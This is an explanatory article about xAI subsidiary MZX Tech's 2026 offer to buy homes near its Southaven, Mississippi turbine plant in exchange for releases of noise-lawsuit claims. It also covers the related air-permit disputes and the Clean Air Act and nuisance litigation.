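# The xAI offer to buy homes near its power plant in Southaven, Mississippi

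## The power plant, its owner and the neighbourhood next to it

Southaven is a city in DeSoto County, in the northwest corner of Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, Tennessee. Since August 2025 the artificial intelligence company xAI has run gas turbines there to make electricity for its data centers. The power plant is large and stands beside a residential neighbourhood, and much of it had no air permit. In autumn 2026 MZX Tech, the xAI subsidiary that owns the plant, offered to buy nearby homes if the sellers gave up legal claims tied to a lawsuit over the plant's noise.

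### xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that also runs inside the social network X, according to the Mississippi Governor's Office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026). Early in 2026, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI and made it part of an AI division named SpaceXAI. SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares to the public in June, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. In news reports from 2026, "xAI" and "SpaceXAI" mean the same business.

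The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which began the civil rights organisation's lawsuit over the plant's air pollution, describes who owns the plant. SpaceX owns xAI, which owns all of MZX Tech, a limited liability company registered in Wyoming with its main office in Texas. MZX Tech owns the plant and its land at 2875 Stanton Road South. Through MZX Tech, xAI therefore owns the turbines that the homeowners complain about, and it is also the company offering to buy their homes.

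### Why the data centers need their own power plant

xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, occupies a former Electrolux factory in South Memphis and holds more than 220,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. Colossus 2, just north of the state line, is where the company now trains Grok, and outside estimates give it more than twice as many chips. Each chip can draw several hundred watts under load. The local grid could not supply that much power as soon as xAI wanted it, Scientific American reported, so the company brought in portable gas turbines instead of waiting for a utility upgrade. The gas burns in Mississippi and the electricity crosses into Tennessee.

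Waiting would have been expensive. Cleanview, a firm that tracks the energy industry, estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of power. At that rate, the 1,200-megawatt permanent plant that xAI is building in Southaven would support $12 billion to $14.4 billion in yearly revenue. Part of xAI's data center income already comes from other companies, including Anthropic, a rival AI developer that agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites.

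In March 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary pledge for AI companies to build, bring or buy their own power, and xAI signed it. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told President Trump that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main source for its supercomputer, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

State and local officials wanted the investment too. Governor Tate Reeves announced in January 2026 that xAI would spend more than $20 billion on a third data center, Macrohardrr, in Southaven itself, and called it the largest economic development project in Mississippi's history. The state exempted the computing equipment from sales and use tax, and the city and county backed the project with fee-in-lieu agreements, which let a company make negotiated payments instead of paying ordinary property tax. Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite,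 spoke of more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in added revenue for the city, the county and the schools. On 5 November, Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Musk had since announced two more data centers there.

### From an old power station site to 69 temporary turbines

The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's file on the address, *MZX Tech LLC*, lists a succession of power companies from 2000 onward, including Duke Energy. The last entry from that period is the revocation of an operating permit in November 2010. MZX Tech bought the 114.49 acres in July 2025, while Colossus 2 was under construction about a mile and a half away. Bakken (2025), in *xAI buys Southaven property*, found the sale in public records with an apparent price of $10. Deeds often list a token sum like this instead of the real price.

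That same month MDEQ told xAI that it could run turbines on the site without an air permit. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reports that the exemption required the turbines to be temporary, meaning that they ran for less than 12 months, and mobile, which MDEQ considered them to be because they sat on trailers. Each turbine, however, weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers end to end, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

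xAI had done something similar in Memphis. It was running temporary turbines at Colossus 1 by 2024, and in 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, counted 35 of them from the air while the company was seeking a permit for 15. An attorney at the center told Scientific American that the surplus machines disappeared from Memphis at around the time similar ones began to arrive in Southaven.

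The number in Southaven then rose for almost a year:

| Date | Temporary turbines at the plant | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | Mississippi Today |
| December 2025 | 27 | NAACP |
| May 2026 | 46 | Scientific American |
| June 2026 | 60 | Scientific American |
| July 2026 | 69 | Scientific American |

xAI gave the state no advance notice of the additions, and MDEQ said in May that it did not have to. By July the plant could generate about 1,775 megawatts, which put it level with the largest power stations in Mississippi.

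Meanwhile, the permanent plant was going through the ordinary permit process. More than 300 people came to a public hearing in Southaven in February 2026, and every speaker opposed the project. In March the state's permit board voted unanimously to let xAI install 41 permanent turbines. An MDEQ permit manager said air modelling showed emissions within federal and state limits. Federal rules require a board to approve a project that meets those limits even if the neighbours object, according to Stribling's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that, based on the company's application, the turbines could release more than 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants and more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Environmental groups are challenging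 the permit.

### The July 2026 order

The first temporary turbines were due to reach their 12-month limit in August 2026, but the permanent ones were late, and xAI asked for more time because of supply problems. On 30 July MDEQ announced an agreed order with MZX Tech. The company would start retiring temporary turbines on 18 August, stop most of them by April 2027 and stop the last by 14 July 2027. Thirteen could run past their 12 months, three of those by up to five months.

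xAI said it was "rapidly removing" the turbines and that monitoring showed air quality meeting or exceeding federal standards. The Southern Environmental Law Center said the state had negotiated the order in secret and given the company another year of unpermitted pollution, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*. The critics have a point about the extra year, but the order is only partly responsible for it. MDEQ had always counted the 12 months separately for each turbine, so one that arrived in July 2026 could stay until July 2027 under the old rule as well. A company that kept adding turbines could therefore run a large unpermitted plant for nearly two years without keeping any one turbine past its 12 months. The order added an extension for 13 turbines and a fixed end date for the whole fleet.

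At the end of August, xAI announced in a post on X that it had "successfully powered down" 11 turbines, as Bennett (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, treated them as gone from the site. Whether they were switched off or removed, 58 would have been left. News coverage from the following two months gives no newer count, and some reporters were still using the figure of 69 in late October.

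### The NAACP's suit and the government's attempts to end it

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April 2026 under the citizen-suit provision of the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. The Act requires a permit to build a plant that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a regulated pollutant, and the permit requires the best available pollution controls. The NAACP calculated that the 27 turbines then on site could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

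The legal argument is about whether a turbine on a trailer counts as "stationary". The NAACP points to a federal rule under which a turbine is stationary if it stays still while running, even if it is mounted on a vehicle so it can be moved. xAI and MDEQ have treated the turbines as mobile equipment that the permit rules don't cover. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

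In June the Justice Department moved to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch. It also filed a declaration in which a Pentagon official called Grok's continued operation a matter of "paramount national security". The following month the department added the backing of Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to correct what *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) described as an apparent mistake in the first filing. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI also moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, that the states hold the main responsibility for air quality, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional.

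On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but had no power to end it. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce the Clean Air Act" (quoted in Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). An appeals court had already refused to pause the proceedings. Four days after the ruling, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking Brown to declare that the case could not go on over the government's objection. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, noted that she had just rejected the same argument.

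xAI lost on 30 October, in the latest ruling. Brown held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that citizen suits are constitutional, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She also held that the NAACP has the right under the Act to bring the case, as Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reported. She accepted that MDEQ had told xAI it needed no permit, but said that the state's view did not bind the court. A ruling of this kind decides that a case may proceed, and Brown did not find xAI liable. Still, it took away the company's main defence.

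Even a complete victory in the lawsuit would help the people next door only in limited ways. The penalties would go to the United States Treasury, so homeowners who want compensation need a different lawsuit. An injunction against the temporary turbines would help less the closer they are to retirement, and it would leave in place the 41 permanent turbines, which have a permit.

### Colonial Hills

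MZX Tech made its offers in Colonial Hills, which Scientific American described as a mixed-income neighbourhood of winding, tree-lined streets. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP. A few houses outside the main residential streets are closer. Krystal Polk owns one directly across the road from the turbines. Her parents built it on land her great-great-grandparents had bought.

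Most of what is known about housing and incomes in Colonial Hills comes from individual families. Taylor Logsdon bought a house there about 11 years ago for $79,000. Her mortgage is about $500 a month, and her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, or roughly $44,000 a year for full-time work. She does not believe they could afford to move. Scientific American gave no census figures to support its description of the neighbourhood as "mixed-income", and one household's budget is weak evidence about the whole area. It does show how a family can live comfortably in a house bought years ago but be unable to afford another at current prices.

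Logsdon also put up three air monitors. Over four months, fine-particle levels around her house exceeded the EPA's daily health standard about a third of the time, which seems inconsistent with xAI's statement about air quality. The monitors could not measure how much of the pollution came from the plant.

### The legal terms

Logsdon is one of the residents who filed the noise suit, *Haley v. X.AI Corp.*, in June 2026. In law, a *nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of their land (a private nuisance) or with a right that the whole public shares (a public nuisance). A *class action* is a lawsuit in which a few people sue on behalf of a larger group with the same complaint. The group they ask to represent is only a *proposed class* until a judge approves it.

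MZX Tech asked each homeowner who accepted its offer to sign a *release*, a contract in which a person gives up legal claims, usually in return for payment. Someone who signs one generally cannot sue over those claims later or share in what other people win by suing.

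## What MZX Tech has offered and how many homes it has bought

MZX Tech's offer became public on 25 September 2026 through a letter it sent to residents near the plant. The Mississippi Free Press reproduced the letter. Ireland (2026) reported in *xAI Moves to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue* that xAI was offering buyouts to people who agreed not to join a lawsuit against it.

The noise suit was then three and a half months old. MZX Tech and xAI had asked the court to dismiss it, and the last brief on that request was filed on 21 September, four days before the letter came out. The docket listed no ruling as of 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Offers to Buy Southaven Homes Near Turbine Plant* (2026). Anyone who sold in October therefore did so without knowing whether the court would dismiss the suit.

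### The letter

The letter is the best evidence of the terms because it comes from the buyer. EconoTimes' *MZX Tech Home Offers Tie Southaven Buyouts to Noise-Claim Release* (2026) reported that MZX Tech offered to buy property in Southaven if the owners released claims related to the noise suit and met other conditions.

News reports have often simplified the condition. The Guardian, whose report of 28 October brought the offer to a wide audience, described it as a requirement not to join the lawsuit. A release of all claims about the noise would go further, because it would also prevent a seller from bringing a case separate from *Haley*. How much a seller gives up depends on a separate release document, which nobody had published by 30 October. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they could not specify all the rights that sellers would lose.

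MZX Tech also denied the suit's allegations in the letter. Companies routinely include a denial when they pay for a release, so that nobody can treat the payment as an admission.

The company wrote that it was buying because it "requires property for its business purposes", but it did not specify how it would use the homes. The phrase could cover housing for staff or a strip of empty land around the plant. The mayor and a realtor have since spoken of housing employees, but the company did not commit to that in the letter.

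The letter doesn't give a price either. In contract law, an offer usually has to be definite enough for the other side to accept it by saying yes, and a proposal to buy a house for an unstated sum rarely is. The letter was therefore closer to an invitation to negotiate, and the binding terms are in the contract that each owner signs. Two neighbours could get different prices, and possibly different conditions. For the same reason, the letter is better evidence of what MZX Tech wanted in September than of what any particular seller agreed to in October.

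### From the letter to the first sales

In July, two months before the letter, residents told reporters that the noise was giving them migraines and sleepless nights, and Mayor Darren Musselwhite advised them to "consider selling", according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* (2026). His remark is not evidence that the company was already preparing an offer.

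After the letter became public, the Memphis Flyer's *SpaceXAI Offers to Buy Southaven Homes to Help Settle Suit* (2026) presented the offer on 28 September as a step towards ending the case. But a day later, The Daily Memphian's *Southaven homeowners by SpaceXAI power plant haven't received offer for their land* reported on homeowners beside the plant who had not received one. Those owners had mixed feelings about selling and about the noise.

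The two accounts could both be true. MZX Tech may have given the letter to residents of some streets before others. An owner who had seen the letter could also have said, accurately, that no offer had arrived, because the letter named no price. The homeowners' accounts are good evidence that the company had not approached everyone near the plant by the end of September, but they don't cast doubt on the letter.

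Musselwhite wrote in a public post on 1 October that the purchases would accompany measures to reduce noise and the switch from temporary to permanent turbines, and that the homes could house specialised employees moving to the city. This was the city's account of the plan, and it included more than the company had stated in its letter.

The first recorded sales date from 9 October, two weeks after the letter became public. A buyer who needs a mortgage usually takes a month or more to close, although a cash buyer can close in a couple of weeks. MZX Tech may have paid cash, or it may have started talking to the first sellers before the Mississippi Free Press obtained the letter, or both.

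By late October, real estate agents acting for xAI were going door to door in Colonial Hills, the Guardian reported, and owners had begun to hear specific offer amounts. Some told reporters that they felt "lowballed", according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI continues Southaven buying spree, but some homeowners feel 'lowballed' by offers* (1 November).

### Where the figure of 418 homes comes from

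The figure most often cited for the buyout, 418 homes, comes from one conversation between a realtor and a resident. The realtor said that this was the target and that 18 owners had already agreed to sell. The Guardian heard a recording of the conversation and reported both figures on 28 October. xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions about them, and MZX Tech has not confirmed them.

Other outlets repeated the story without some of the original caution. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceX buying out 418 homes near flagship AI data center* presented a target as purchases already under way, and described the target as an entire neighbourhood. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's SpaceXSI offers to buy hundreds of homes* (2026) attributed the number to the realtor in its text, but its headline described the company as offering to buy hundreds of homes. These reports add no independent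 support for the figure because they all rely on the same recording.

The recording is good evidence that a realtor working on the purchases gave those numbers to a homeowner, but weaker evidence that the numbers are right. Someone inventing a target would be more likely to say 400 than 418, so the realtor may have been working from a list of addresses. But an agent who wants a signature has a reason to make a buyout sound large and well advanced. An owner who believes that hundreds of neighbouring houses will soon be sold, and that 18 households have already agreed, may worry about being the last one left.

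xAI could afford to buy all 418 homes in its target. The Guardian put the average house price in the area at about $180,000, which would make the total roughly $75 million. Anthropic alone pays xAI more than that every two days for data center capacity. This does not mean xAI has decided to buy the homes, and the target can change if owners refuse to sell or the company's needs shift.

Even at 418 homes, the buyout would reach only a small part of the noise suit's proposed class, which has more than 10,000 potential members according to the complaint. At two or three people per house, 418 homes would account for around 800 to 1,250 of them. A court has not yet approved the boundaries of the class, so its final size could be quite different.

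### How many homes MZX Tech has bought

Completed sales are better documented, because a deed in the county's land records names the buyer and the property. The Daily Memphian's *Three homeowners have sold to SpaceXAI, DeSoto records show* reported three purchases on 17 October. Royer (2026), in *3 homes, several acres in Southaven sold to SpaceXAI affiliate*, reported the same three on 20 October and gave the streets as Cedarcrest Drive, Brookhaven Drive and Charleston Cove. The Guardian found five purchases in the county records by 28 October, and the Daily Memphian counted seven by 1 November.

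| Date of report | Homes | Share of 418 | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 and 20 October | 3 bought | 0.7% | County property records |
| 28 October | 5 bought | 1.2% | County property records |
| 28 October | 18 owners agreed to sell | 4.3% | Realtor, on a recording |
| 1 November | 7 bought | 1.7% | The Daily Memphian's count |

The count of purchases is well supported, but the target of 418 is unconfirmed, so these percentages are only as reliable as that figure. They also assume that every purchase was in the area the realtor meant. The five purchases the Guardian reported were all in the neighbourhood, but the Daily Memphian placed its seven in the Southaven area, which could include a house outside the neighbourhood.

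If all seven sales took place between 9 October and 1 November, MZX Tech was buying about two homes a week. At that rate it would need almost four years to buy 418 homes. I would not rely much on this projection, because the first few weeks of a buying campaign are a poor guide to the rest.

The realtor's other figure, 18 agreements to sell, is easier to test. Owners agree to sell before they hand over the deed, so 18 agreements and five recorded sales could both have been accurate on 28 October. If the realtor was right and those owners completed their sales, county records should show at least 18 sales within a few months. By 1 November, they showed at most seven of those 18.

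Residents have described some agreements to sell. Gavin Foust said in the Guardian's report that elderly neighbours of his had just agreed to sell, but that he would refuse because of the requirement not to sue. A renter told Mississippi Today that their landlord had accepted an offer. These homes can't be added to the count, since they may already be among the seven or the 18. Foust's account also suggests that the condition in the September letter was still part of the offer a month later.

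The land records are strong evidence that MZX Tech bought a particular house, but they don't show which claims the seller gave up. A release is a private contract, and the parties don't have to file it with the county when they record a sale.

Reports by 1 November put the number of homes MZX Tech had bought at seven, and the total may have risen since. The company was also buying land, including several acres in October, so counting all its deeds would overstate the number of homes. On 5 November, The Daily Memphian's *Musk confirms two additional sites near Macrohard data center* reported that the company and its subsidiaries were still acquiring land in Southaven.

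### Why the deeds do not show the price

Anyone can look up who bought a house in DeSoto County, but Mississippi is a *non-disclosure state*, which means that actual sale prices do not go into the public record. MZX Tech's deed for the plant site therefore showed only $10, a token sum that marks the transfer as a sale. SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, called the figure a placeholder.

In some other states, an outsider can work out the price from the transfer tax, which rises with the property's value, but Mississippi has no such tax. Mortgage records can also help someone estimate the price because they usually show the size of the loan, but a cash purchase creates no mortgage record.

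Owners in Colonial Hills are at a disadvantage when they negotiate because MZX Tech knows what it has paid for every house, while they know only what their neighbours are willing to tell them. TechSpot reported that the company was offering market value, but some owners say the offers were too low, and the seven deeds don't show which account is correct.

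## What the company, the city and the residents say about the offer

xAI has said very little in public about why it is buying homes. The September letter gives only a need for property, and Mayor Darren Musselwhite has done most of the explaining since then. He does not speak for the company, but his statements are the fullest case for the offer that anyone has made.

### The case for the offer

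In late October Musselwhite told the Guardian that the buyout had several purposes, including providing homes for some employees. Bot Mutiny quoted him as saying it was also "a goodwill gesture from a good corporate citizen" to people who "perceive the industrial development near them as a negative". He had been more sympathetic to the neighbours in a post on 1 October, calling the noise "a legitimate concern", according to EconoTimes. That post linked the purchases to noise control and the change to permanent turbines.

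The best argument for the offer is that owners who like their homes or think the price is too low can ignore the letter and stay. Those who hate living near the plant get a willing buyer, and the company gets housing for its staff. The release also makes commercial sense, because a company that buys a house partly to settle a complaint will not want the seller to sue over it afterwards.

MZX Tech also runs the plant that makes some of these owners want to leave, and those who refuse to sell will still hear it. Their choice is therefore less free than in an ordinary house sale, where the buyer has no influence over how pleasant the house is to live in. The mayor described the offer as goodwill, but in its letter the company gave business needs as the reason and asked for a release in return. That makes the offer a trade, though a trade can still leave both sides better off.

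xAI denies the lawsuit's claims about noise. It has said "we care deeply about being good neighbors" and that it has varied its power output and built sound-dampening walls. The Mississippi Free Press reported that the company finished a $7 million barrier on the east side of the property in late November 2025 and pledged to add a $12.8 million berm, a long bank of earth, planted with evergreens. Musselwhite told a city meeting in January 2026 that the berm was "projected to make a tremendous difference". He also said he had measured the noise in the neighbourhood with a decibel meter and that the levels were often "unacceptable".

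The mayor has therefore conceded more than the company has. A careful company might spend nearly $20 million on noise control just to avoid conflict, and the spending is not a legal admission. But the wall, the berm and the mayor's own readings are hard to reconcile with his later suggestion that the problem is how some people perceive industry.

### The mayor's case for the plant

Musselwhite supports the buyout because he supports the whole project. In January he projected that xAI would bring $60 million a year into DeSoto County by 2028, including $20 million for Southaven's general fund, according to Desoto County News' *Residents present petition against xAI to Southaven aldermen*. The city could then hire police, improve parks and repair infrastructure without relying on federal grants. The mayor called this opportunity a "tremendous game-changer". The $20 million would add about 24%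 to Southaven's annual budget of about $83 million.

The state made a similar case. Governor Reeves's office described the investment as "record-shattering", and the governor promised hundreds of permanent jobs and thousands more through subcontractors. The jobs are the weaker part of the argument, because the new Southaven data center was to employ 145 people at first, and dozens of employees of a logistics firm lost their jobs at the site after xAI bought the warehouse.

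The revenue figures are projections from an official who backs the project, and the money depends on xAI building what it has announced. They could also be too low, because Musk has announced more data centers since January. Accurate figures would be a reason to want the plant, but they wouldn't show that the neighbours have received a fair deal, because the benefits would go to the whole city and county while the noise mostly affects the streets nearby. At the Guardian's average price of $180,000, one year of Southaven's projected share would buy about 110 homes. The city could in principle use some of its gain to compensate the people who live with the noise, but Musselwhite has proposed spending it on public services. The buyout, which comes with a release, is the most direct way for a Colonial Hills homeowner to get any of xAI's money.

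Musselwhite, who grew up and went to school in Colonial Hills, disputes the charge that he sacrificed the neighbourhood. He told the January meeting that nobody "loves Colonial Hills like I love it". He also said it was the last place where he would put people's health at risk.

The mayor has also argued that the plant is where industry belongs. In August 2025 he wrote that the site was in Southaven's industrial zone, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025), and he later said that part of the area had been industrial for decades. This argument is fair against someone who buys a cheap house beside a working factory and then complains, but much weaker against Krystal Polk, whose parents built their house many years before the city zoned the land for industry. Taylor Logsdon, one of the plaintiffs, bought her house nearby when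 the site was idle, about five years after the state revoked the old power station's operating permit.

By September 2026 the city had agreed to give MZX Tech a 51-acre police and fire training site directly across from the plant, in return for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new facilities. Musselwhite called the deal "an unprecedented private investment in public safety facilities", according to Desoto County News' *Southaven to relocate police, fire training center in land-swap deal*. xAI plans to build a data center of roughly 660,000 square feet on the training site.

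Alderman Charlie Hoots told Strebig (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*, "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse." Hoots cast the only vote against the data center's design plans. He worried that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished" and wished the city had an ordinance on data centers.

The mayor is not a neutral adviser to homeowners on the buyout, though his arguments may still be right. The city has sold land to the same buyer and expects that buyer's money to pay for nearly a fifth of its enlarged budget.

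Other officials were more ambivalent in interviews with Scientific American. Alderman George Payne said it was hard for any community to turn down such a project, and that AI scared him "to death". Another alderman, William Jerome, defended the company, saying it had done nothing illegal, but said he would advise other cities to put data centers far from homes. Both men said they would hold xAI to its promise of a quieter permanent plant, though Payne answered "I hope so" when asked whether he fully believed it.

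### Owners who want to sell

The coverage includes much less from people who have sold than from those who object. Gavin Foust's elderly neighbours, who agreed to sell in October, are described by him but not named. Royer identified the first three sales by street. The reasons for selling must therefore be inferred largely from what residents have said about living near the plant.

Jason Haley, the named plaintiff in the noise suit, has owned his house for 20 years. He first heard the hum in August 2025 while working in his yard and assumed that a neighbour had left a leaf blower running. The hum was still there when he came back from a trip a week later. He told the city's aldermen in January that his home life had become "torture", that he was losing sleep and that earplugs gave him little relief. City officials told him and his neighbours that neither the police nor code enforcement had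 the authority to act. Haley also asked what the noise would do to property values, and doubted that the permanent turbines would solve the problem.

Haley has chosen to sue, but another owner with the same experience could reasonably decide to sell. The state has already approved 41 permanent turbines, so the plant will remain after the trailers are gone. Ordinary buyers may back out once they hear the noise from the garden, but MZX Tech already knows about it and still wants the house. An elderly couple may prefer a guaranteed sum this autumn to a possible share of a judgment several years from now, in a case that has not yet survived a motion to dismiss.

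A renter told Floodlight that she and her husband would probably move to put "some distance between us and xAI", even though the buyout could not pay them because they have no house to sell. They had lived in the same apartment for nearly 10 years and had hoped to stay while they saved for a house and paid down her student loans.

The seven purchases reported by 1 November are evidence that at least some owners found the terms acceptable, but weaker evidence that those owners were happy. Someone who preferred the money to staying near the plant might have stayed for life if the plant had never started up. Not every seller lived with the noise. At least one was a landlord, whose tenant then had to leave.

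### Owners who refuse

Foust has given the clearest reason on record for refusing the offer, which is that he would have to agree not to sue. Dropping that condition might change his mind, but a higher price might not.

His position means that he keeps living with the noise, and his right to sue will bring him money only if a court eventually rules for the residents or the company settles. But people value the right to take a powerful neighbour to court for reasons beyond the expected payment. It is also one of the few ways a homeowner can press the company to make the plant quieter, and a seller who signs a release gives up that right along with the house.

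For other families, the difficulty is giving up their land. CBS News' *Elon Musk's data centers are pushing out a family that's owned land* (2026) described a family that has owned land since "before people of color were allowed to". Polk's parents built their house when, she says, few Black families in the area owned property. Intruders once wrote "KKK" in the gravel outside. The family stayed, and dozens of relatives came to gather at the house for holidays.

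Polk and her husband had been planning to renovate the house as their long-term home when the turbines started. "Everything's up in the air with it," she told the Mississippi Free Press in January. On the Fourth of July she cancelled the family gathering because of the noise and her fears about the air.

Polk is also angry about how the company treated her. Years earlier, representatives of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public utility that supplies the region, had visited the house several times to explain a gas plant it was building nearby. She remembered them as friendly and respectful. No one from xAI came to the door before the company began work, she said, and its representatives have since stopped members of her family near the property and asked what they were doing there. She and her children now carry tax records to prove that the land is theirs.

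Some residents say that nobody consulted them about the project. Jerome, one of their elected representatives, told Scientific American that a nondisclosure agreement he signed a few days before the project became public prevented him from discussing it.

CBS published its report in August, a month before the offer became public, so it isn't evidence that Polk has turned down MZX Tech. But her history does show why an offer at market value could fail to persuade someone like her. A house's market price is what another buyer would pay for it, which doesn't account for four generations of family memory.

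Logsdon has a more practical reason to stay, since she doubts that her family could afford to move. She has also long been attached to the house. She moved up her wedding at 20 so that she could buy it, because state law barred her from buying it alone before she turned 21. Her children, all 12 or younger, say the noise keeps them awake. She does not oppose AI or Musk, and her son used to want to be like him. She said that "Elon probably doesn't know" that the plant stands between two neighbourhoods.

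### The plaintiffs' lawyers and the organised opponents

The residents' lawyers warn that they cannot list every right a seller would give up, and that to their knowledge no court has reviewed or approved the offers. In their suit, the residents seek damages for emotional distress and lost property value, as well as disgorgement, which would make the defendants hand over profits. "Our homes are supposed to be a sanctuary for us against the world," Robert Wiygul, one of the lawyers, said in a June statement carried by Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026).

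These lawyers have an interest in the outcome, because every owner who signs a release is one fewer possible member of the class they hope to represent. Their warning is still sound. Nobody outside the negotiations can judge a contract they have not seen, but an owner who has one can ask an independent lawyer to read the release before signing.

Shannon Samsa, a health-care worker, founded the main local group against the plant, the Safe and Sound Coalition, with help from Logsdon. In January the group brought the aldermen a petition with about 700 signatures. Desoto County News reported that Samsa presented it and that the signers came from Colonial Hills and the neighboring city of Horn Lake. The Mississippi Free Press reported that Haley left it with the board and described the signers as Southaven residents.

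The petition asked for residents to be heard on the development, according to The Daily Memphian (2026). At the meeting, the coalition demanded an immediate halt to operations at the plant, according to The Daily Memphian's *North Mississippi* page. Samsa objected that the turbines' temporary status let the company avoid public notice and air monitoring. She listed strokes, heart attacks, asthma and cancer among the risks of the emissions, and warned that people would die. When Musselwhite described what the new revenue would pay for, she replied, "Not all money is good money, mayor." The coalition counts at least 10 schools, three daycares and 27 churches within two miles of the plant.

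Seven hundred signatures are a lot for a local dispute, but they do not show what most residents think. They also predate the buyout by more than eight months, and someone who signed in January might gladly sell in November. Still, the offer does not meet the coalition's demand that the company remove the nuisance from the neighbourhood. The buyout moves some residents away but leaves the plant running, so it does not help children who attend those schools but live outside the area where MZX Tech is buying.

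After the court refused to dismiss the air pollution case on 30 October, Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP in it, defended the right to sue as a principle, saying that citizens "have the right to defend themselves in Court". Its statement was about the Clean Air Act, but Foust is refusing to sell for much the same reason.

### Four points of disagreement

The people in this dispute disagree on four questions:

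1. What does a seller sign away? The company presents the release as one condition of a sale. Foust will not accept it at any price he has mentioned, and the plaintiffs' lawyers cannot say how far it reaches.
2. Is the noise a harm that the law should recognise? xAI denies the claims. Musselwhite accepts that the noise is a real concern but points to city readings below the local limit, while the plaintiffs say it has taken away their sleep and the use of their homes.
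3. Is the price fair? Some owners think the offers are too low, and even a full market price may not pay for another house or for land that a family has held for generations.
4. What will become of the neighbourhood? The mayor expects homes for employees beside a quieter plant. Some residents fear a company town, and neither account settles what happens to tenants or to the owners who stay.

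## What a seller gives up, and whether a court would uphold it

How much a seller loses by signing MZX Tech's release depends on the strength of the noise suit, how Mississippi law compensates people for noise, and the wording of the release. A court would probably enforce a clear release of noise claims. The company's position would be weaker if its agents misled owners into signing, because federal judges can protect people who might belong to a class action.

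### The noise suit

Three people who help run the local campaign against the plant sued xAI, MZX Tech and SpaceX on 8 June 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of Mississippi (*Haley v. X.AI Corp.*, case 3:26-cv-00148). The plaintiffs are Jason Haley, vice director of the Safe and Sound Coalition, and two of its board members, Taylor Logsdon and Preston Herrington, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Musk is not a defendant, according to *Musk's xAI, Spacex Hit With Class Action Over Data Center 'Nuisance'* (Scarcella, 2026).

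The plaintiffs blame both the turbines and the equipment that cools them. SuperTalk Mississippi reported that they describe squealing, roaring, rumbling and humming, along with vibration that travels through buildings. In WCBI's *Class action lawsuit filed over xAI facility noise in Southaven*, Logsdon said the worst hours run from after midnight until four or five in the morning.

One of the law firms in the case lists five legal claims in Miner, Barnhill & Galland's *Class Action Lawsuit Against xAI, SpaceX, and MZX Tech Over Alleged Noise* (2026):

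- Private nuisance.
- Public nuisance, for which a private person normally has to show a harm different from everyone else's.
- Negligence, for failing to take reasonable care to control the noise.
- Negligence per se, which treats breaking a protective law as carelessness in itself.
- Negligent infliction of emotional distress. Mississippi courts ask for evidence of real harm here, and general testimony about worry is rarely enough.

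Private nuisance is the claim that best fits the facts. In *Biglane v. Under the Hill Corp.* (2007), the Mississippi Supreme Court upheld a finding that loud music from a Natchez saloon was a nuisance to the couple next door, even though the saloon was there before they moved in. Many Southaven residents are in a better position on that point because they moved in long before the turbines were installed.

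The plaintiffs want money for the lost enjoyment of their homes, for distress and physical effects, and for lost property value. They also want punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct, disgorgement of profits, and an injunction to reduce the noise. Residents said the company's sound barrier had done little (Lin, 2026, *Southaven residents sue Elon Musk's xAI alleging harm from gas turbines*).

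Mississippi caps punitive damages at $20 million for a defendant worth more than $1 billion, such as xAI. If a court applied that cap once to the whole case, each of 10,000 class members would get at most $2,000 before legal fees. To win any punitive damages, the plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence of malice or reckless disregard for others.

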